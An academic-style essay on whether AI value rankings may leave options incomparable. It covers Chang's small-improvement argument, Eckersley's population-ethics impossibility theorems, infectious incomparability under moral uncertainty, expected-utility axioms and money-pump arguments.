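Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, argued that calling two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal, requires as much argument as calling one of them better. Both are claims about value, so someone who can't decide isn't being modest by saying that there is no right answer. A person with no argument either way is uncertain and should say so. Likewise, an AI system that withholds a verdict only because it found the arguments inconclusive should report that it doesn't know the answer, not that the options are incomparable.

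The small-improvement test is not enough alone, though it resembles the argument Dworkin asked for. A judge may accept its premise that neither A nor B is better only because it has failed to find a winner. If one weight on honesty is correct but the judge knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the judge's answers will fit the test's pattern even though the true ranking has no gap.

Chang answers this objection with cases in which ignorance is implausible. In one, a person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. They then try a slightly more fragrant tea, which they like more than the first, and judge that neither it nor the coffee tastes better. They seem unlikely to be missing any fact about their own taste. In another case, a committee compares the published work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea. After reading everything, taking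 advice and arguing at length, its members conclude that neither philosopher's work is better. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for either philosopher.

The tea example is convincing but narrow, because few moral questions are about how something tastes to the person asking. In the committee example, a critic can say that the members missed something. Chang replies that the critic must then explain why careful people make this mistake so often. The critic might answer that very different things are hard to compare. But this difficulty explains doubt better than it explains a confident judgment that neither candidate is better.

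Chang also has an argument that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. If the salary of one of two very different careers rises from very low to very high, that career starts out worse than the other and ends up better. It seems that a single dollar could never take it from worse to better, so there must be a salary at which it is neither. It can't be equal to the other career at that salary, because fifty cents less would then make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and a single dollar would separate worse from better. So at some salary it is neither better than the other career, nor worse, nor equal to it.

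This is a substantive argument of the kind Dworkin wanted. But an epistemicist can reply that one particular dollar does make the difference, though nobody knows which, and Broome can reply that the change happens across a blurred range. Although Wang describes epistemicism as a minority position among philosophers, it is the hardest account to rule out in a particular case, since almost any hard comparison might have an answer people have overlooked.

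Dworkin's point also counts against complete rankings. Scoring A above B implies a claim about value, and a system that scores everything implies such a claim about nearly every pair, usually without an argument. A system without a good argument should therefore withhold its verdict and say that it doesn't know, unless it has grounds to say more.

### Four principles that conflict

Another argument for gaps starts from general principles that are each hard to reject but that no complete ranking can satisfy together, so it doesn't depend on anyone feeling torn between two options. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) takes his examples from population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well off they are. Eckersley thinks these problems already arise for systems that help allocate doctors' time or medical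 funding, because such systems trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher, has proved many theorems of this kind. One of them uses four principles, which apply when other things are equal:

- Quality: there is some population of people with equal and very high welfare that is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
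- Addition: it does not make things worse to raise the welfare of everyone who exists and add people whose lives are worth living.
- Inequality aversion: for any well-off group, there is a larger, badly-off group such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same welfare, at a given level between the two.
- Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and gives each of its members more welfare than anyone has in the other, it is better.

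Some invented numbers show how these principles conflict. Suppose lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, and population P is one of the excellent populations that the quality principle describes.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| Q | 1 million at 101 and 199 million at 1 | 300 million | 1.5 |
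| R | 200 million at 2 | 400 million | 2 |
| S | 200 million at 3 | 600 million | 3 |

We can go from P to Q by making everyone in P slightly better off and adding 199 million people, so by the addition principle Q is at least as good as P. By inequality aversion, R is at least as good as Q, provided that the badly-off group in Q is large enough. R also has a higher total and average. By dominance, S is better than R, and therefore better than P. But by the quality principle, P is at least as good as S, so the four comparisons form a cycle. Dominance is essential because it makes S strictly better than R; without a strict step, all the populations could be equally good.

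Familiar theories avoid the contradiction by breaking one of the principles. If we rank populations by total welfare, S comes first and P last, which breaks quality and leads to the repugnant conclusion. If we rank them by average welfare, P comes first and Q last, which breaks addition.

Eckersley points out that if an AI learns its values from human supervisors who compare outcomes two at a time, the same tension will appear in their answers. If their answers follow all four principles, a model that gives each population a single score must contradict at least one answer.

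### Why one gap is not enough

Eckersley's remedy is to let a system report that it cannot rank some outcomes. Some existing systems let people decline to compare two options, but treat a refusal as either missing information or a sign that the options are nearly equal. Eckersley thinks people sometimes decline because they are torn between aims they can't trade off. A partial order can represent this by leaving the pair unranked.

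A system that accepts addition, inequality aversion and dominance can't avoid the contradiction by leaving only P and S unranked, because those three principles together make S better than P, which violates the quality principle. The same thing happens if the system leaves any other single comparison in the cycle open, because the other three comparisons form a chain that ranks the two populations in a way that contradicts the fourth principle. A partial order that contradicts none of the principles must therefore leave at least two of the four comparisons open. Eckersley's proof applies in the same way to cycles of any length.

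Leaving two comparisons in the cycle unranked can be enough to avoid a contradiction. The system can rank S above R and R above Q, and leave P unranked against both Q and S. It must then leave P unranked against R as well, although that comparison wasn't part of the cycle. If P were at least as good as R, it would also be at least as good as Q, and if R were at least as good as P, S would be better than P.

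These gaps affect the principles differently. Addition only requires that Q be no worse than P, so a system that leaves P and Q unranked satisfies it. Quality requires that P be at least as good as S, which isn't satisfied if the system leaves them unranked. Eckersley calls a principle "uncertainly satisfied" when a system leaves the relevant comparison open instead of giving the opposite verdict. But someone who is sure that P is at least as good as S will think the system has missed something true.

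### Spreading confidence over complete rankings

A system could instead accept that some complete ranking is correct and divide its confidence among several candidates, as a person might among moral theories. Eckersley shows that this approach also has a drawback that can't be reduced below a certain minimum. He derives that minimum from limits on the probabilities of pairwise comparisons, but there is a shorter proof.

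Consider a cycle with n principles. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of them. Let p₁ be the probability that the correct ranking breaks the first principle, p₂ the probability that it breaks the second, and so on. We find each of these by adding up the probabilities of the rankings that break that principle. When we add p₁ to pₙ together, we count each ranking once for every principle it breaks, which is at least once. The probabilities of all the rankings sum to 1, so

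p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1.

If all n of these numbers were below 1/n, their sum would be below 1. So at least one of them is 1/n or more.

With four principles, the system must give at least one of them a 25% chance or more of being broken. It can reach this minimum by giving equal probability to four rankings that each break a different principle:

| Ranking, best first | Principle broken | Probability |
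|---|---|---|
| S, R, Q, P | Quality | 25% |
| P, S, R, Q | Addition | 25% |
| Q, P, S, R | Inequality aversion | 25% |
| R, Q, P, S | Dominance | 25% |

The last ranking is absurd because it places R above S, although both contain 200 million people and everyone is worse off in R. Hardly anyone would give it a 25% chance of being correct. But each principle the system is certain of raises the minimum doubt it must have about at least one of the others. If it is certain of dominance, the other three probabilities must sum to at least 1, so one of them must be at least a third. If it is also certain of inequality aversion, it must give either quality or addition at least a 50% chance of being false.

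The bound also lets us check models that learn to compare outcomes. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of the four comparisons in the cycle. The four chances of violation then sum to only 40%, but they would sum to at least 100% if they came from probabilities over complete rankings. Eckersley notes that we can't interpret such outputs as uncertainty about one consistent ranking, and that a system which acted on them would contradict itself.

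### Which comparisons should stay open?

Eckersley concludes that systems which make high-stakes decisions shouldn't use complete rankings, and he conjectures that certainty about goals would also make powerful AIs more likely to disempower people. But the theorems show only that no complete ranking satisfies all four principles, so another response is to give up a principle. Michael Huemer, for example, defends the repugnant conclusion, and anyone who accepts it can reject quality and keep the other three. Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" need not be transitive, so outcome A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

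Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build any one of these answers into an AI while people remain so uncertain and divided about them. This is a good reason not to treat one principle as certainly false, but it is not a reason to think that the populations are incomparable, because people can be uncertain and divided about a question that has an answer. His reply therefore supports his probabilities more than his partial orders. To show that there are true gaps, he would need the further argument that Dworkin demanded.

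The theorems also don't determine which comparisons to leave open, and a bad choice can do harm. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Arrhenius examines a proposal by the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson. They choose a "critical level" of welfare, subtract it from each person's welfare and add up the results. An extra life then improves the world only if its welfare is above the critical level. Since they don't think any one critical level is correct, they use all levels from zero to some positive limit, and rank one population above another only if its total is higher at every level.

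This is the same method as unanimity over weightings, and it produces the gaps described above. If the limit is 10, P scores 100 million and S scores 600 million at a critical level of 0. At a critical level of 10, P scores 90 million and S scores minus 1,400 million, so the two populations are unranked. Populations Q, R and S are the same size, so raising the critical level lowers their scores equally and doesn't affect their order.

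However, the method also leaves easy comparisons open. Suppose one population is a single person in agony, at a welfare level of minus 100, and the other is thirty people at level 5, whose lives are worth living. At a critical level of 0, the scores are minus 100 and 150, so the thirty people are better. At a critical level of 10, the scores are minus 110 and minus 150, so the one person in agony is better. Because the ranking depends on the critical level, the method returns no verdict. Arrhenius shows that this can happen however many people are in agony and however much they suffer, as long as the other population is large enough. Broome's version, in which the critical level is vague, also fails to rank these pairs and merely classifies them as borderline cases.

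Arrhenius thinks that leaving two populations unranked requires a reason. If one had more liberty and the other had more welfare, there might be no correct way to weigh the two values, and leaving the populations unranked would make sense. But his theorem compares populations that differ only in size and their members' welfare. Someone might still find it impossible to weigh small gains for many people against large losses for a few. Even then, Arrhenius argues, it should be possible to rank the populations once enough people gain, whereas under the critical-level method they stay unranked however large the population with low welfare becomes.

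## What happens when one moral theory is silent and another is not?

People can be unsure whether a comparison has an answer. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can rank all four populations in Eckersley's cycle, while someone who uses a range of critical levels leaves some of them unranked. A person who finds both views plausible needs a way to combine a theory that gives a verdict with one that gives none.

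Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty, and it can remain when every other relevant fact is known. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do either way, but not how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

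### Weighing theories by how likely they are

The rule that MacAskill and his co-authors use by default treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. Each theory scores every option for choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The person also has a credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, we multiply its score on each theory by the credence in that theory and add up the results:

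expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + … + pₙcₙ(A).

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. On an impartial theory, a gift to an effective malaria charity scores 1,000 and a gift to close relatives scores 10. On a theory of family duties, the scores are 40 and 60. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in the first theory and 0.6 in the second. The charity's expected score is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the relatives' is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The charity has the higher expected score, even though the winner thinks the family theory is more likely to be true, because far more is at stake on the impartial theory. People wear seat belts for the same reason, although they probably won't crash.

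### How a slight doubt can remove every verdict

The rule needs a number from every theory. If one theory gives an option no score, the sum is missing a term and has no value. Comparing options raises the same problem, because finding how far A is ahead of B overall requires the difference between them on each theory, and a theory that treats them as incomparable gives no such difference. This holds for any credence in that theory above zero, however small. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, calls this the problem of infectious incomparability.

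The problem is hard to contain because any chance of conflict causes it. Suppose that on some theory beauty and welfare are always incomparable. If there is any chance that option A would produce more beauty and less welfare than option B, the expected difference in value between them is undefined. Almost every real choice carries such a chance, so anyone who gives the theory any credence would be left with almost no verdicts.

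Moral nihilism is the extreme case. The philosopher Jacob Ross defines it as the view that no option is better than any other and that no two options are equally good. On a "uniform" theory, by contrast, all options are equally good. A uniform theory adds the same amount to every option's total, so it never affects which option ranks highest, and even someone 99.9% sure of it can act on the remaining 0.1%. Nihilism gives no amount to add, so the totals are undefined. MacAskill thinks we should all give nihilism some credence because many intelligent philosophers defend it.

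### How far can a gap spread?

A theory that returns no verdict may still limit how far apart two options could be, and calling the difference between them "undefined" discards that limit. In the example of the novel, the frank reply A and the kind reply B get no verdict, but neither scores more than 1.6 points above the other under any admissible weighting.

We can use this information by working with completions of a theory, which are full sets of scores that agree with every verdict the theory does give. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule on which A is better than B overall if A has the higher expected score on every completion of every theory. This is the rule of unanimity with completions in place of weightings.

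Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a theory that puts A ahead of B by 6 points, and a credence of 0.1 in a theory that gives no verdict on the pair. The first theory contributes 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points to A's lead. The result depends on how widely the second theory's completions vary.

| A minus B on the silent theory | Contribution at credence 0.1 | Expected difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
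| −20 to 20 | −2 to 2 | 3.4 to 7.4 | A is better |
| −100 to 100 | −10 to 10 | −4.6 to 15.4 | no verdict |

The turning point is a range of −54 to 54, since 0.1 × 54 = 5.4. If the credence in the silent theory drops to 0.01, the turning point widens to a range of −594 to 594. A bounded gap therefore stops mattering once the credence in the silent theory is small enough. If the completions have no bounds, any credence above zero leaves the overall comparison without a verdict.

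MacAskill and his co-authors similarly distinguish mild from radical incomparability. On a mild view, becoming an outstanding clarinettist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, but there is no verdict between becoming an excellent clarinettist and becoming an excellent philosopher. They find such views reasonably plausible and think the effects are tolerable, because most pairs of options would still get a verdict. On a radical view, no gain in one value ever makes up for a loss in the other.

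Their example of a radical view is a theory on which one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is worse for nobody. Someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, and gives this theory the remaining 0.01%, can either save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. Under utilitarianism, saving the lives scores 1,000,000 and preventing the headache scores 1. Under one completion of the radical theory, preventing the headache scores a trillion and saving the lives scores 1. Weighted by credence, utilitarianism adds about 1 million points in favour of saving the lives, and the radical theory adds about 100 million in favour of preventing the headache. Other completions favour saving the lives, so there is no verdict. The three philosophers find radical views implausible but think they deserve a credence above zero.

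### A gap is not a missing exchange rate

These calculations assume that a point on one theory is worth a point on the other. That is often doubtful, because most theories leave the size of a point arbitrary, as temperature scales do with the size of a degree. If one theory values only happiness and another values only virtue, neither determines how much happiness is worth a given amount of virtue. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares adding up such scores to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. It calls finding a common scale for them the "easy" problem, because philosophers have proposed several solutions. The "hard" problem concerns theories that don't provide such scores, such as those that only rank options.

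Suppose the second theory in the example instead puts B ahead of A by 5 of its own points. If each of these points is worth k points on the first theory, A's expected lead over B is 5.4 − 0.5k, so A wins if k is below 10.8. We then need only the exchange rate k to compare the options. If the second theory has no verdict, even a known exchange rate may not settle the matter, because there is no single difference to convert.

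A theory can also lack a way to compare some values and still share a unit with another theory. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that two theories that agree on why pleasure matters can use a unit of pleasure as their common measure, even if only one of them also values beauty. This works even if that theory has no way to weigh beauty against pleasure.

### Can we leave the silent theory out?

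Ross argued that we can ignore nihilism in practice. Suppose someone is 99% sure of nihilism and has a 1% credence in a theory on which they should steer a runaway trolley to the left. Nihilism gives them no reason to steer right, so the small reason to steer left is unopposed. The argument seems to rely on the general principle that if some theories favour A over B and none favour B over A, we should choose A.

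MacAskill shows that this principle can produce a circular ranking. In one example, a world government is choosing among three policies. Policy A leads to a billion people at welfare level 4, a billion at level 2, and some environmental damage. Policies B and C cause no environmental damage. B leads to two billion people at level 2, and C leads to five billion at level 2 and five billion at level 1. The government divides its credence among three theories, each of which ranks only one pair of policies.

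| Theory | What matters | Only verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | Average welfare, but only between populations of the same size | A beats B |
| Environmentalist | Average welfare and the environment, which are incomparable | B beats C |
| Egalitarian | Total welfare and equality, which are incomparable | C beats A |

No theory opposes any of these verdicts, so the principle favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. MacAskill therefore proposes a weaker principle, which favours A over B only if every theory that doesn't favour A rates A and B as equal. This avoids the circle, but it no longer allows anyone to ignore nihilism, since nihilism doesn't rate options as equal.

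Tarsney repairs the principle with a definition of equality from Broome. Two options count as equal if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is also better than the other, and both are better than the same things. All options pass this test under nihilism, because nothing is better than anything. Policies A and C fail it under the person-affecting theory, because A is better than B and C isn't. So the repaired principle sets nihilism aside without producing the circle, but it can't set aside ordinary incomparability.

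Tarsney also worries about nihilists who reject every claim about what anyone should do, including the principle itself. Someone who is 99% sure of this kind of nihilism must think the principle is almost certainly false. They would have reason to follow it only if it applied to people whether or not they believed it.

MacAskill's own solution in 2014 was to work out which options each theory permits before combining the theories, rather than after. Suppose someone is 99% sure of utilitarianism and 1% sure of nihilism, and can save a billion happy people. Utilitarianism requires them to save the people, and nihilism permits either choice, so they should save them. Nihilism no longer makes the combined verdict undefined, because it now provides a usable answer, "either is permissible."

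Under this method, the world government still chooses in a circle when it compares two policies at a time. MacAskill accepts that, although others may be able to exploit people who choose in circles by offering them a series of trades. The method also doesn't account for how much might be at stake on the silent theory. Suppose we swap the credences in the earlier example, so that the silent theory has 0.9, and let its differences run from −100 to 100. The expected difference then lies between −89.4 and 90.6, but we would still choose A under this method because the other theory contributes 0.6 points in its favor.

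Tarsney also suggests treating tiny credences in incomparability as part of a wider problem. An option with a tiny chance of an infinitely good result and a tiny chance of an infinitely bad one has no expected value either, yet investors reasonably still calculate expected returns. Decision theory needs some way to handle tiny probabilities anyway, and one proposal lets people ignore those below a threshold. But Tarsney admits that this doesn't help someone whose credence in incomparability is substantial, and a credence of 0.1 surely is.

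### Giving the silent theory a limited say

MacAskill and colleagues later gave a different answer. They question the assumption that a theory's completions share a unit with utilitarianism when the theory can't compare its own values. They treat the two theories as having no common unit and apply their general method for such cases, which is to rescale each theory's scores so that both have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

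In the headache example, the options are to save the lives, prevent the headache or do nothing. Divided by a million, the utilitarian scores are 1, roughly 0 and 0. The completion of the radical theory that disagrees most with utilitarianism gives roughly 0, 1 and 0 after rescaling. Both sets of scores have a mean of about 1/3 and a variance of about 2/9. The radical theory can therefore favour preventing the headache over saving the lives by at most 1 point, so the expected score for saving the lives is higher by at least about 0.9999 − 0.0001 = 0.9998.

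Rescaling turns an unbounded gap into a bounded one. In this example, saving the lives would be the preferred option whenever credence in the radical theory is below one half. But the rescaling method imposes that bound, not the radical theory itself.

The book reports an objection to this reply from Tarsney. Utilitarianism and a theory that values both pleasure and beauty but treats them as incomparable seem to agree on the value of pleasure, so it seems wrong to treat the two theories as having no common unit. MacAskill and his co-authors are not fully convinced, but they suggest that we could instead rescale the two values inside the second theory so that pleasure and beauty have the same variance. That keeps the common unit, but it sets an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty for making decisions, even though the theory holds that there isn't one.

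### Doing without a common scale

Other rules avoid exchange rates. Under My Favourite Theory, people follow whichever theory they find most credible. Under My Favourite Option, they choose the option most likely to be right. The Borda rule, borrowed from voting, scores each option on a theory by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, then weights that score by the credence in the theory.

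Under My Favourite Theory, a silent theory with a credence of 0.1 has no effect if another theory has a credence of 0.9. But if the silent theory has a credence of 0.51, the simplest version of the rule permits both A and B, and the theory that favours A has no effect.

Johan Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, but his *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) argues that it can lead people to choose worse by the standards of every theory they find credible. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6. They will then choose between a bold option and a safe one, and the options' scores will depend on which theory the paper supports.

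| The paper supports | Option | Score on theory 1 | Score on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the paper supports becomes the favourite, and the bold option is best on that theory, so My Favourite Theory always picks it. Suppose theory 1 is true. There is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so always choosing the bold option has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe option scores 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if theory 2 is true. The person can work this out before reading the paper, and without an exchange rate, because each calculation uses only one theory's scores.

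My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and equal variance also pick the bold option if applied only to the options available at the time. The objection therefore applies to the 2020 reply to infectious incomparability as well. To avoid it, a defender could equalize the variance over all possible options, weighted by the person's original credences about them. Gustafsson replies that what a conscientious person should do now can't depend on their original credences. The person could instead make a plan at the start and stick to it, but then they would have to ignore the new evidence.

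Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids the trap. If the two theories' points are worth the same, the bold option has an expected score of 3.4 after the paper arrives, and the safe option has 4. Gustafsson thinks any exchange rate is probably arbitrary. Even on a universal scale of value, two versions of utilitarianism could differ only in the size of their scores, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally. But he thinks the rule may still be the best available, since even an arbitrary rate prevents the mistake if the person never changes it. His argument concerns theories that score every option, however. Once the theories share a common scale, an unbounded gap can spread again.

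### Filling the gap or living with it

Toby Ord suggested in conversation that a person could pick any completion of each incomplete theory and stick to it. This always gives a verdict, but the choice of completion is arbitrary. MacAskill points out that someone with a 1% credence in nihilism could pick a completion that makes it right to let a billion happy people die.

Makins fills the gap with the person's own desires. He asks how much the person would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how the option scores on that theory. This works even for the Ten Commandments, which forbid lying but don't give it a score. Two people with the same moral beliefs may then get different verdicts because one cares more about morality. Makins accepts this because he is asking how people can best pursue their own ends. But a person who imagines that liberty and welfare are incomparable may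 have no preference either. An AI would also need desires from somewhere, so its designers would still have to decide what it should want when its alignment target has a gap.

The remaining option is to accept the gaps. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* represents an incomplete theory by a set of scoring functions and considers several rules for acting on them. Under one lenient rule, an option is permissible if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected score. When the scores have no bounds, rules like this permit almost everything, excluding little more than options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

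The paper argues that such cases are rarer than they seem. Giving $5,000 to a malaria charity is better than giving $4,999, and both are better than bombing a school. A theory that only ranked these options couldn't make the difference between donating and bombing larger than the difference between the two donations, which is absurd. So a believable theory probably includes at least rough information about how much better one option is than another, and its gaps are more likely to have limits.

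Another problem arises when both theories have gaps. In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds two theories equally likely, and each theory has two acceptable scoring functions. The expected scores depend on which functions we pair.

| Function for theory 1 | Function for theory 2 | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 4.5 | 1 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 2 |
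| First | Second | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | First | 2 | 1.5 |

There is no verdict if only the top two pairings are allowed, and A wins if only the bottom two are. Allowing all four avoids an arbitrary choice and again gives no verdict, but it can include combinations that make no sense. Suppose two theories put the same imprecise value on self-realization, and only one of them also values happiness. An outcome that contains both must score higher on the theory that values both than on the other, whatever self-realization is worth. If we let the value of self-realization vary separately on each theory, some pairings will reverse that order. A system that stored each theory's range of scores without recording how the scores are linked across theories would therefore withhold some verdicts that the theories support.

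## Does rationality require a complete ranking?

Many economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that an agent that leaves some options unranked can lose things it values and gain nothing in return. They have used this argument to support two claims. The first is that it is irrational to leave options unranked. The second is that capable AIs will come to rank everything, because they will notice that gaps in their rankings lead to losses or because training will remove the gaps. Either claim could be true without the other. Leaving options unranked might be a mistake that never does any harm in practice, and AIs might end up with complete rankings for reasons unrelated to rationality.

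### What the expected-utility theorem assumes

Both claims often lean on the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the question of why we should expect agents to maximize expected utility. The theorem starts from four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries. One is completeness, and the other three are:

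- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some mix of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mix is worse than Y.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome o a number, such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when

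Σ p(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) · u(o).

This theorem assumes completeness. It describes agents that already rank every pair of lotteries, and its proof contains no argument that they should. It also isn't about losses or exploitation.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that some people defend the premise by pointing out that "people, in the end, make choices". But Wang's traveller, who books Lisbon over Barcelona, may have found the two cities incomparable and picked one. The statistician Leonard Savage took a subtler approach and worked with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete by definition, because two options can't each be preferred to the other. However, incomparable options can then make it intransitive. In the novel example, A+ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A. Transitivity would imply that A+ is not preferred to A, even though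 A+ is more honest and kinder.

### Utility without completeness

The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Someone might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the chances were reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact point at which they would switch. Aumann doubted that a rational person must have one. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of the theory in which incomplete preferences still have a utility function. A preferred option still gets a higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. For example, if we score the replies to the novelist with a weight of 0.5 on honesty, A+ gets 6.0, A gets 5.5 and B gets 5.5. The function correctly puts A+ above A, but it also puts A+ above B, a pair on which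 the standard gives no verdict. Aumann (1964) later found that one of his theorems was false as stated, and repaired it with stronger assumptions.

A set of utility functions can avoid this false verdict. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that if preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, a set of utility functions represents them exactly. One lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. This is the unanimity rule from the novel example, with utility functions instead of weightings. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), which calls completeness "highly artificial", derives a similar family of functions in a setting based on quantum theory.

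The method has an odd consequence for lotteries. Suppose the assistant could also send a middling reply D, which scores 5.5 on honesty and 5 on kindness. D is incomparable with A and with B. But a coin toss between A and B has an average score of 6 on honesty and 5 on kindness, so it beats D under every admissible weighting. The assistant should therefore prefer the toss to D, even though neither A nor B is better than D. This breaks a principle called Negative Dominance, which holds that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that preferences with gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom. Agents with complete rankings never have to choose between the two. The conflict is a real objection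 to the plausibility of dropping completeness, but it doesn't leave the agent open to a sure loss.

### How a gap can cost a penny

Sartre's student does lose something in Broome's puzzle. He turns down a safe passage to stay with his mother, then leaves her for a dangerous one. Decision theorists have built an argument on this pattern, called a money pump, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

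Suppose an agent owns an apple and prefers it to the same apple minus a penny. It can't rank an orange against either option. A trader offers to swap the apple for the orange. The agent doesn't prefer the apple, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the apple for the orange plus a penny. The agent doesn't prefer to keep the orange, so it may accept again. It now has its apple back but is a penny poorer, and it could have avoided the loss by refusing both offers. This can happen even if the agent knew about both offers from the start. An agent that found the apple and the orange equally good would refuse the second swap, because it would prefer the orange to the apple minus a penny.

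Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) accepts that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent may refuse either offer and leave the trader with nothing gained. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would refuse the first. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be. The first must be irrational, because by the second the apple is gone and the agent only gives up an orange that it doesn't prefer to what it gets in return. And since the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on what the agent happens to do later, the first swap is a mistake even if the agent then keeps the orange. This yields a precautionary rule that an agent should take what it can have now if going on could leave it with something worse and couldn't leave it with anything better.

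The rule protects the agent from that trader, but another trader can use the rule against the agent. The second trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one. If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the apple.

| Offer | What the agent gets by accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | The apple, minus one penny |
| 2 | The apple, minus two pennies |
| 3 | The orange |
| 4 | The orange, minus one penny |

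Suppose the pennies are too few to break the gap between the fruits. A careful agent works backwards:

- At offer 4, it can't rank the apple against the orange minus a penny, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3, it can have the orange. Refusing might leave it with the orange minus a penny, and couldn't lead to anything better than the orange, so it should accept.
- At offer 2, it therefore has a choice between the apple minus two pennies and the orange. It can't rank them, so it might choose either.
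- At offer 1, it can have the apple minus one penny. Refusing might cost it two pennies, and couldn't lead to anything better, so it should accept.

The agent pays a penny for an apple it already had. By chaining many such rounds together, the trader can take a large sum.

Gustafsson sets out the assumptions the argument needs. It must be irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The gap must be symmetrical, so that if a small fee on the apple doesn't break it, some small fee on the orange doesn't either. Preferences must count as irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. The assumption critics attack most is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. Gustafsson doesn't require an agent to have considered every pair of options, only to have a procedure that would rank any two it compared,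 much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

The argument covers every possible situation, so it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever meet such a trader. Gustafsson says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that orderly preferences are useful. His argument therefore supports the claim about rationality but gives little reason to predict that AIs will lose the gaps in their preferences.

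### An agent that remembers what it turned down

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the argument, citing a 2023 reply by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its ranking should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. An agent that swaps its apple for the orange will then refuse the apple minus a penny, because it turned down the whole apple earlier. It keeps the orange, which it doesn't rank below the apple, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

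The policy also keeps the agent from losing money on the four offers. If the agent refuses the orange at offer 3, it can't accept the orange minus a penny at offer 4, so it can count on keeping the apple. It no longer has a reason to pay at offer 1, so it ends up with one of the fruits without paying.

Thornley also shows that an agent never has to act against its preferences to follow the policy. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y, but the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than A. Z is worse than Y, so it is also worse than A. An agent that foresaw this choice would have known that both options were worse than A, and wouldn't have turned A down. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can reason backwards from them.

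The policy does require memory. Someone who was given an orange and someone who traded an apple for one have the same options when the trader offers A−, but only the second must refuse. An agent that considers only its present options can't tell these cases apart. It could avoid the loss by always keeping the orange, but that would amount to ranking the orange above A−. The memory can be fairly small, since the agent can forget any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option. But if an AI restarts without its records, or hands a task to a copy that doesn't have them, one instance could make the first swap and the next could make the second.

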